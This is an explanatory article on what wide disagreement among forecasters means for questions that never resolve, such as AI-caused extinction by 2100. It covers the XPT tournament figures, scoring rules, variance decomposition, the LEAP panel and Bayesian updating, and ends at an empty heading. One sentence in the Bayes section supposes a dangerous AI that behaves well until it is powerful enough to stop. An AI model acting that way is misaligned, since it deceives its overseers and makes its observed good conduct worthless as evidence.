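# What a wide spread between forecasters means on questions that never resolve

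## Questions that never resolve and how far apart forecasters are on them

People who study forecasting usually work with questions whose answers become known, such as who will win an election or whether the gold price will rise. They then compare the result with the probability each person gave beforehand. An *unresolvable question* is one whose answer will come too late to score the forecasters, or will never come. One example is whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100. Nobody can confirm before then that humanity has survived the century, and if it hasn't, nobody will be left to record the answer.

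Skilled forecasters disagree widely on such questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs and studies forecasting tournaments, asked AI specialists and generalists with proven forecasting records for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist said 3%, and the median generalist said 0.38%. For a later project the institute recruited 22 people from the two extremes of the debate. The worried side put the chance at 25% and the sceptical side at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave these figures in the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

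The *spread* is the distance between different people's probabilities for the same question. A wide spread on an ordinary question is a minor, temporary problem, because the outcome soon shows who was closer. If the question can't be resolved, the reader has to judge by other means how much of the spread comes from knowledge, how much from misunderstanding, and how much from the people themselves.

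### Forecasts, scores and odds

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 100% that expresses how likely someone thinks an event is. One outcome cannot prove a forecast of 20% right or wrong, since the forecaster allowed for both possibilities, but many outcomes can show whether a person's forecasts are well calibrated. A person is well calibrated if about a fifth of the events they give 20% happen, and their forecasts match the outcomes in the same way at every other probability.

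To rank or pay forecasters, a tournament needs a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. A common one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance and reports 20% will score 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it does not, so she expects a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she reports 5% instead, she expects 0.1825, and if she reports 50%, she expects 0.25. In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *r* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)², which is lowest only when *r* equals *p*. A *proper scoring rule* is any rule under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

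Many natural-looking scoring formulas don't make honesty the best strategy. If the tournament penalised the distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed an event had a 20% chance would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 20% and 0.20 for reporting zero. She would do best to report zero for every event she thought unlikely, which is especially bad when forecasting disasters.

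Differences between small probabilities are easy to misjudge, and converting them to odds helps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% is odds of 0.25 and 50% is odds of 1. Moving from 50% to 59% raises the odds from 1 to about 1.4, while moving the same nine percentage points from 90% to 99% raises them from 9 to 99. A small gap in percentage points can also mean a large difference in odds near 0%. Forecasts of 0.38% and 3% are less than three points apart, but their odds differ by a factor of eight, and two officials who used those forecasts to decide how much to spend on prevention could set very different budgets.

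The generalists in the 2022 comparison were *superforecasters*, people with a record of forecasting consistently more accurately than others. The label comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project found such people among ordinary volunteers in forecasting tournaments funded by the US government. The volunteers answered questions on topics such as foreign elections, commodity prices and protests over a year or two. A *domain expert* is a specialist in the subject of the question, who may or may not have a forecasting record.

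### Why a question may never resolve

The most common obstacle is time. A question about how many people engineered pandemics will kill over the next 25 years may have a clear answer, but forecasters will learn it only after most of the decisions that depended on it have been made.

Questions about what would have happened if events had gone differently can never resolve. One example is whether COVID-19 would have killed fewer people if every government had closed its borders in January 2020. That didn't happen, so nobody will ever be able to look up the answer. Advice to governments contains many such claims, because saying that a measure reduces a risk means comparing a world with the measure to one without it, and only one of those worlds will exist.

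Scoring fails on extinction questions for a different reason, even when the date is close. Suppose a forecaster believes that humanity has a 3% chance of dying out by 2030, and a tournament will grade her forecast with a Brier score in 2031. If humanity survives, her penalty grows with the probability she reported. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to grade her. She can be penalized only if humanity survives, so her best report is zero, whatever she believes. The Brier score is therefore not a proper scoring rule for this question, although it is for elections.

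Finally, a question may be too vague to settle. "Will AI turn out badly for humanity?" could mean many things. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the definitions of AI risk he found in earlier writing ranged from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. Careful drafting can remove some of this vagueness. His team spent about six months on definitions and gave participants around three pages on what counted as an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Question writers can also appoint a judge. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. That question will resolve, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as the technology's progress.

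A question about human extinction by 2100 resolves too late to reward today's forecasters, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to pay them. This removes the incentive to be accurate, since, as Karger remarked, it is hard to make anyone care about ten dollars for being accurate about 2100. Forecasters also get no useful feedback. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) treats rapid feedback on accuracy as a precondition for learning, and nobody forecasting in 2022 can learn from a result that arrives 78 years later. Nor can organisers use the outcome to tell good forecasters from bad ones, which is how superforecasters were originally identified.

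A tournament can use nearer-term questions instead, but Karger and colleagues note that those that resolve quickly and cleanly are of debatable relevance to the distant risk, and that plainly relevant ones may take decades to resolve. The existing evidence about forecasting skill comes from the quick, clean kind. Superforecasters earned their records on horizons of up to about two years, and most research on how to elicit forecasts concerns events whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Trusting anyone's forecast of 0.38% for the year 2100 means extrapolating from that evidence to much longer horizons and much smaller probabilities.

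Waiting for the outcome would do little to show which forecaster was better. Suppose humanity reaches 2100 without an AI-caused extinction. A forecaster who had said 3% would take a Brier penalty of 0.0009, and one who had said 0.38% would take a penalty of 0.00001. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now place about 50.7% of that trust in the second. Survival barely separates them because both expected it. Telling them apart would take many comparable risks, each with its own outcome.

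### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to collect forecasts on such questions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Karger and Tetlock had applied for funding in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which includes a much-cited table of his own estimates of the risks to humanity, and many people were claiming to have foreseen COVID-19. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group of informed people thought about all these risks together.

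The full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), by Karger and colleagues, covers 169 forecasters. Of these, 80 were experts (32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate), which leaves 89 superforecasters. Some published summaries swap the two figures and give 80 superforecasters.

The experts were volunteers. The institute wrote to university departments, companies and think tanks, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and chose from about 500 applicants. Karger calls them a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has long treated extinction risk as a priority. The expert medians therefore describe this particular group, and a random sample of AI researchers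 might well have answered differently.

The sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described forecasts over the short term (under three years), the medium term (ten years) and the long term (thirty years or more). Every participant had to answer the core questions on extinction and catastrophe, giving separate probabilities on most of them for 2030, 2050 and 2100. *Extinction* included a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. *Catastrophe* meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 further questions, such as how much money developers would spend on the largest AI training run, or when an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers. There were 59 questions in all. The institute later counted 172, apparently by treating each date and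 part as a separate question.

Participants made their forecasts in four stages. They first worked alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams, discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the mixed teams debated and revised again. In the last stage, each team read other teams' conclusions and had a final chance to update. Participants recorded their reasons as well as their probabilities at every stage, and by Karger's estimate they wrote more than five million words.

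Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes, which is the "persuasion" in the tournament's name. For questions that would resolve in time, the institute put money in escrow and promised bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For the long-run questions, participants gave their own beliefs and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the institute rewarded them for the accuracy of those predictions. The headline medians come mainly from the beliefs, which carried no reward or penalty. These beliefs are careful and well-argued opinions, but they were given without the incentive that makes a Brier-scored forecast worth trusting.

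### What the forecasters answered

The medians below all cover the period to 2100. Karger reported them to Rodriguez and Harris. In the rows about a single cause, "experts" means specialists in that field.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
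| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The last row is the most informative because the two groups agree on natural disasters. If experts simply exaggerated every danger, or superforecasters dismissed every danger, they would have disagreed about asteroids and supervolcanoes too. Natural disasters leave a geological record from which anyone can estimate a rate. The groups disagree about risks that have no past count to start from.

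How the two groups' disagreements compare across risks depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war in percentage points. As a ratio, the gap on nuclear extinction is almost as wide as the gap on AI extinction. It is small in percentage points only because both groups think nuclear extinction is very unlikely.

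The groups also disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about what would follow from it. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2060. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. All these forecasts were made by 31 October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

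The medians leave out most of the disagreement, because they don't show how far apart the members of each group were. One participant has since said that he put extinction from AI at 22%, nearly sixty times the superforecasters' median. A member of one team held that human extinction could not happen unless God decided on it. Even on natural causes, where the groups' medians coincide, one superforecaster went from 0.01% to 2% after a teammate suggested an alien invasion and the organisers confirmed that it would count as natural. The 20% of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers had a median of 0.09% for AI extinction, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

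The confidence intervals in the report can make forecasters seem closer together than they are. For extinction from any cause, the top of the 95% interval is about twice the bottom for superforecasters and three to five times the bottom for the expert groups, according to a reader's calculation in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. These intervals measure how precisely the sample determines each group's median, not how far apart its members are, so an interval can be narrow even when some members' forecasts differ by a factor of a thousand.

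Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, used the XPT forecasts of future biological catastrophes to weigh the benefits of faster science against its dangers. He treated the forecasts as the gold standard but warned that they might still be wrong and that the two groups disagreed substantially. Anyone who uses the tournament this way has to decide which group to believe or how to combine their forecasts.

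### Four months of argument

The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups together. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, moving slightly away from the experts' view.

Whether this counts as convergence again depends on the measure. The gap between the two medians fell by about half, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio of their odds fell only from about 13 to about 8. The change is statistically significant if one treats the forecasts as independent, but they were not, because the forecasters had spent months arguing in teams. Karger put little weight on the test. He also noted that the experts might have been responding to the news of those months rather than to the superforecasters. In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential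 risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially changed the other's forecasts, and suggest that participants were looking for confirmation of what they already thought.

Karger read the exchanges as they happened and found their quality very uneven. He said some felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In the better ones, a participant pointed out a fact that another had overlooked, and the other thanked them and changed the forecast. In others, an expert would cite Ord's book as the basis for a number, a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and the two would repeat themselves.

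Several participants left complaints under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled spending about ninety minutes on an initial forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for a response, by which time he had forgotten the details. His team had a dozen mostly anonymous members, and many of their notes looked hasty. He thought teams of three to five would have worked better. Another participant doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated arguments and had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. By other accounts, some answers were so careless that they were incoherent, giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. One superforecaster thought the discussion had reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages ran for nearly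 three months.

According to figures one commenter took from the report, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts also dropped out.

Karger answered the complaint about engagement by saying that critics can make it of any study, and that the XPT got more sustained attention from experts and superforecasters than earlier work on these risks. He added that he saw good and bad discussion from every group. This is a fair defence of the tournament when compared with earlier work, which was mostly quick surveys. It is a weaker defence of the finding that argument does not change minds, because hurried notes read a week late are a poor test of that. Karger partly conceded this, saying that with hindsight he would have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure.

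He more readily conceded that drop-out was a problem. He called it a big one for measuring how far people changed their minds but a small one for the overall medians, because those who stayed hardly moved and those who left would probably not have moved much either. The claim about those who left is a guess, since they were no longer there to ask. Losing half the experts could also have distorted the result in a way he did not mention. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the expert median would fall without anyone changing their mind, which might explain part of its drop from 6% to 3%. Drop-out does not affect the initial forecasts, which people made in private before anyone had reason to quit, and those forecasts already show a twelvefold gap.

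As of late 2026, no outcome has settled the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions have resolved without showing whose long-run view deserves more trust. The next batch is due to resolve in 2030. Since 2025, the institute has also been collecting forecasts from a standing group of experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

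## Separating real disagreement from noise, wording and format

When one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 5% chance and another gives it 0.05%, they may really expect different things, or one of them may have answered in a hurry, misread the question, or had little feel for how 5% differs from 1 in 2,000. If both answered carefully, they may disagree about which future is coming or about what would happen in it. Clearer wording can remove misunderstandings, but not disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

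### Careless answers and very small numbers

The blogger titotal reports in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the XPT's AI experts put the chance of near-term extinction at anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. On extinction from AI by 2100, the highest superforecaster answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding the few people who answered exactly zero. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

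Each end of a range depends on a single answer. Someone who types a decimal point and ten zeros may have a worked-out argument or may just mean "no". A zero is even harder to interpret, because the forecaster may think extinction is impossible or may have rounded down. Rounding 0.001% to zero makes no visible difference on a chart in percentage points, but it moves the answer infinitely far on a chart in factors of ten. The middle half of the answers is a more reliable guide, and for most groups and questions it still covers a factor of ten or more.

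The superforecasters' estimates differed by larger factors for 2030 than for 2100, which would be odd if the spread came only from ignorance of the distant future. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, and people who rarely use probabilities that small may choose among them almost arbitrarily. Real disagreement could also produce this pattern, because extinction within eight years would take several unlikely steps, and small differences over the probability of each step multiply.

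### Different readings of one question

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, surveys participants about once a month with five or six questions, and tries to prevent misreadings by giving them background data and detailed rules for settling each question. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and accurate answers can earn prizes under proper scoring rules. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which included 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. The team still had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because so many people had misunderstood it.

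The team itself misdescribed the answers to another question. It had asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be borderline could answer 23% because she expected that share of the panel to call it rapid. Another could give the same answer because he saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the team corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute post that had announced the results.

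Even when a question has a precise resolution rule, forecasters who expect the same events can give different probabilities. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) summarises LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who had foreseen it exactly might have given a high or a low probability, depending on how much attention she paid to the word "initial".

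### Percentages, one-in-X answers and reference examples

A survey of the public that accompanied the XPT gives striking evidence that format matters. About 900 college graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. The institute then surveyed the same group again, this time giving ten examples of known probabilities, such as a coin flip and a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asking for answers in the form "1 in X". Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which are reductions by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

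The second survey asked for odds in a 1-in-X format instead of percentages, and it also showed people a list of rare events. People sometimes attribute the result to the format alone, but the survey can't show how much each change contributed. In a follow-up, Karger's team removed the lowest-probability examples from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. Karger thought these respondents might be badly calibrated, or might be using the lowest number listed to say that the risk was very low.

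The second set of answers was not obviously better than the first. A 1-in-15-million chance of extinction from any cause is 600 times lower than the 1 in 25,000 that both XPT groups gave for natural causes alone. The reference examples may have stopped people from giving 5% to anything they thought unlikely, but made their answers much too low.

Reference examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to what he said was the right answer, about 1 in 50,000. One good guess proves little, but questions like this have known answers, so researchers can use them to test which format works best. Karger's collaborator Pavel Atanasov was running such an experiment in 2024. Results from a few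 hundred participants showed that some ways of asking about rare events produced more accurate forecasts than others.

People can also misread the 1-in-X format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think a 1-in-700 chance is larger than a 1-in-500 chance because 700 is the larger number. It suggests presenting the same figure in more than one format. Forecasting surveys could similarly show people their answer in the other format and ask whether they still agree with it.

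People who share an attitude can choose very different percentages to express it. Karger recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and then put the probability at about 15%. That is five times the median of the XPT's AI experts, whom most people would call worried.

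Format alone can't explain why the XPT's experts and superforecasters disagreed, because both groups answered in the same format. It would have to affect the two groups differently. Karger's team had not tried the reference examples on either group by the time of the interview. The effect may be weaker than in the public, since many of the experts already had a number in mind and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. But even a much weaker effect could match the whole gap between the groups on extinction from AI, if a change of format moved superforecasters' answers by a factor of eight and left the experts' unchanged.

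### Uncertainty within forecasters and disagreement between them

Even when everyone has understood the question and answered with care, a panel's forecasts can cover a wide range because each person is unsure and because different people expect different things. Statisticians separate these two causes with the *law of total variance*, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

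Imagine picking a forecaster at random and then drawing an outcome from the range she considers possible. Call her own mean *m*ᵢ, her own variance *v*ᵢ, and the average of all the forecasters' means *m*. The distance from an outcome *y* to the overall mean has two parts:

*y* − *m* = (*y* − *m*ᵢ) + (*m*ᵢ − *m*)

Squaring both sides gives (*y* − *m*ᵢ)² + (*m*ᵢ − *m*)² + 2(*y* − *m*ᵢ)(*m*ᵢ − *m*). Now average over all the outcomes this forecaster considers possible. The first term becomes *v*ᵢ. The last becomes zero, because her outcomes average out to her own mean. Averaging over all the forecasters then leaves:

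total variance = average of *v*ᵢ + average of (*m*ᵢ − *m*)²

The first part is uncertainty within forecasters, and the second is disagreement between them.

Murphy and colleagues applied this to the LEAP questions on which experts gave a range as well as a central forecast. Disagreement between experts made up 51% of the variance, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. On one question, about the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, and disagreement accounted for 47% of the variance. The exact split depends on the curves the researchers fitted to each person's answers, especially at the extremes. But if the split is roughly right, getting all the experts to agree on a central forecast would remove only about half of the variance.

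The panel's make-up does not seem to explain these results. People with ties to effective altruism were 28% of the respondents but 14% of those invited, and the overall results hardly changed when the team gave these respondents less weight. Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers also gave similar answers on average. Most of the disagreement was between people in the same profession.

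### Which future, and what happens in it

Two people can disagree about economic growth because one expects faster AI progress, or because they expect the same progress to have different economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes by asking economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants also forecast how the US economy would do, both overall and if each scenario came true.

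The paper illustrates the method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects economic growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it 10% and expects growth of 6% or 2.4%. Their overall forecasts are:

A: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4%

B: 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.76%

A's and B's forecasts are 1.64 percentage points apart. If both gave rapid progress a 25% chance, A would forecast 3.5% and B 3.3%, and the gap would shrink to 0.2 points. Most of their disagreement is therefore about how likely rapid progress is.

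The remaining 0.2 points understate how much A and B disagree about the consequences. A's forecast is two points higher than B's if progress is rapid and 0.4 points lower if it isn't, so the differences partly cancel out. If both thought rapid progress 60% likely, their forecasts would be 1.04 points apart.

The law of total variance can make the same separation for a whole panel. It splits the variance into a part between scenarios and a part within them, then splits each part into uncertainty and disagreement. In the example, each forecaster also has a range around each growth figure, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points under rapid progress and 0.6 points otherwise. The part between scenarios is 89% of the total variance, but 78 of those 89 percentage points come from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and only 11 come from disagreement between forecasters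 about it.

The real answers looked very different. These are the shares of variance for economists and AI specialists together:

| Outcome | Own uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 79.1% | 15.5% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 69.1% | 26.3% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
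| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 84.0% | 13.7% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 44.7% | 51.5% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 79.2% | 18.7% | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The fourth and fifth columns are easy to confuse. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a thread that attributes the 5.2% of variance between scenarios to disagreement about AI capabilities. Most of that share is each expert's own uncertainty. Disagreement about the scenario accounts for less than half a percent of the variance in every row. This seems to strengthen the paper's main conclusion that experts disagree mostly because they expect highly capable AI to affect the economy differently, and hardly at all because they expect different rates of AI progress.

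That conclusion is too broad for the forecasts about 2050, because the scenarios stop at 2030. An economist who expects AI to overtake people in 2035 would give rapid progress by 2030 a low probability but still forecast large changes by 2050. The calculation would count her difference from her colleagues as disagreement about economic effects, although it is about the speed of AI progress. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it misses any disagreement about which of those is more likely. This may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios about the labour force rises from 14% of the variance in 2030 to 52% in 2050. The 2030 forecasts avoid the problem of later progress, but they leave AI hardly any time to change the economy.

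The scenario probabilities are also less stable than such precise shares suggest. The median economist in this study gave rapid progress a 10% chance, but when LEAP included a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, its median economist gave 20%. The researchers suggest that different samples or timing could explain the gap. They also excluded some answers from the variance calculation, including 7% of the economists' forecasts for growth in 2030, 22% of the AI specialists' and 38% of the public's.

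### How much the speed of AI progress changes the risk

LEAP's ninth survey used slow and rapid scenarios for a much graver question. It asked for the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe, again meaning that over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for the experts:

| Catastrophe from AI by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
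|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that scenario, and about 30% if progress is slow.

The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, with no quartiles and no superforecaster figures, so it shows how much the scenario matters to a typical expert but not how far apart the experts are. The medians do show how much of a spread the scenarios could explain. Suppose everyone accepted 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and disagreed only about which was coming. Their forecasts could differ by at most a factor of five, from 2% for someone certain of slow progress to 10% for someone certain of rapid progress. Two forecasters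 who gave rapid progress a 10% and a 40% chance would arrive at 2.8% and 5.2%, less than a factor of two apart. If forecasters differ by a factor of 100 or more, most of the gap has to come from something else, such as what they expect within a scenario or how they handle small numbers.

One disagreement of this kind appears in the experts' written reasons. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters thought smaller disasters slightly more likely than experts did. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public.

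The scenario mattered less for crime. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, an increase of about half. The median expert also expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two through 2040, but saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian if progress is rapid.

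### When forecasts differ by factors

Dividing up variance works well for growth rates, where a difference of one percentage point means much the same anywhere on the scale, but badly for very small probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of probability *p* has its own variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If one forecaster gives 3% and another 0.38%, the XPT medians for extinction from AI, disagreement between them makes up only 1% of the total variance, and the other 99% counts as uncertainty within each forecaster. For the 25% and 0.1% in the institute's later project, disagreement makes up 14%. The arithmetic is correct, but anyone who used these shares to measure disagreement would conclude that forecasters whose probabilities differ 250-fold mostly agree.

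The forecasters with the highest probabilities also largely determine the variance between forecasters. Suppose nine people say 0.1% and a tenth says 25%. If five of the nine lowered their answers to one in a billion, a millionth of their original value, the variance would change by less than 1%.

Taking logarithms makes such differences visible, because equal factors become equal distances. When forecasters multiply probabilities together, logarithms can also show where a gap comes from. Suppose one person gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and catastrophe a 25% chance if progress is rapid, while another gives 10% and 1%. If neither sees any danger without rapid progress, their overall forecasts of catastrophe are 10% and 0.1%, a hundredfold gap. Their views on progress differ by a factor of 4 and their views on its consequences by a factor of 25, which account for about 30% and 70% of the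 gap on a logarithmic scale.

Logarithms also have drawbacks. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and on a log scale the step from one in a billion to one in a million is as large as the step from 0.1% to 100%. The division into factors also fails if either person thinks slow progress is dangerous too. The overall probability is then a sum of two products, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't separate into a part for each belief.

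## What people with the same evidence can still disagree about

Separating scenarios shows which beliefs two forecasters disagree on, but not why they hold them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, splits the gap between their forecasts into a difference in what they believed before seeing the evidence and a difference in how strongly they think the evidence points one way.

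### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write P(*H*) for the probability of a claim *H*, and P(*H* | *E*) for its probability given some evidence *E*. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities of the claim and of its opposite:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E*)

P(not *H* | *E*) = P(not *H*) × P(*E* | not *H*) / P(*E*)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(*E*) and leaves:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

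The *prior* is the probability a person starts from. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A forecaster who starts at 1% and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 triples her odds and ends at about 2.9%.

For two forecasters, A and B, dividing one person's odds by the other's gives:

A's odds / B's odds = (A's prior odds / B's prior odds) × (A's likelihood ratio / B's likelihood ratio)

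Suppose A gives extinction from AI by 2100 a 20% chance and B gives it 0.12%, as the two sides did at the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's later project. Their odds are 0.25 and 0.0012, a factor of 208 apart. If they interpret all the evidence the same way, the whole factor comes from their priors. But they could also have started from the same prior and disagreed slightly about each piece of evidence. If there are ten independent pieces, and for each one A multiplies the odds by a number about 1.7 times as large as B's, the differences multiply to roughly 200.

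Now suppose new evidence arrives, and both accept that each piece has a likelihood ratio of 2:

| Pieces of evidence | A | B | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 208 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 0.95% | 65.7 | 208 |
| 6 | 94% | 7% | 87.0 | 208 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 55% | 44.4 | 208 |
| 15 | 99.99% | 97.5% | 2.5 | 208 |

In odds, A and B are exactly as far apart as when they started, although someone looking only at the percentages would think that six pieces of shared evidence had driven them apart and fifteen had reconciled them. The gap in percentage points closes because both probabilities approach 100%, and for most decisions the difference between 97.5% and 99.99% doesn't matter. Evidence against the claim would also bring the percentages together, but near 0%. Six pieces that each halve the odds would leave A at 0.39% and B at 0.002%.

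### When priors wash out

Statisticians say that priors "wash out" when enough shared evidence makes the starting point irrelevant. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind, known as *merging of opinions*. It concerns two people who start with different priors, watch the same stream of data indefinitely and update by Bayes' rule. Their predictions about the whole future of the stream converge if their priors meet a condition called absolute continuity (QuantEcon, *Merging of Opinions*). In plain words, the two people must agree on what events are possible (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”*). Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes the people the theorem covers as rational and "not too opinionated".

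An XPT participant who sincerely gave human extinction from AI a probability of zero was too opinionated in this sense. Odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by, so no evidence could move that person's forecast closer to anyone else's.

For everyone else, the theorem sets no deadline. If one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 arrived every five years from 2031, A and B would be at 94% and 7% in 2056, and the fifteenth piece would arrive in 2101, a year too late. Election forecasters, by contrast, get new polls every week.

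The evidence that does arrive may also fail to distinguish the two views. Suppose A thinks that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was powerful enough to stop behaving well. For A, good behaviour is then as probable from a dangerous system as from a safe one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and A's odds don't move. If B thinks that each report of good behaviour halves the odds of disaster, six reports will widen the gap between their odds from a factor of 208 to about 13,000, even though both have updated correctly given their assumptions.

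### Aumann's agreement theorem

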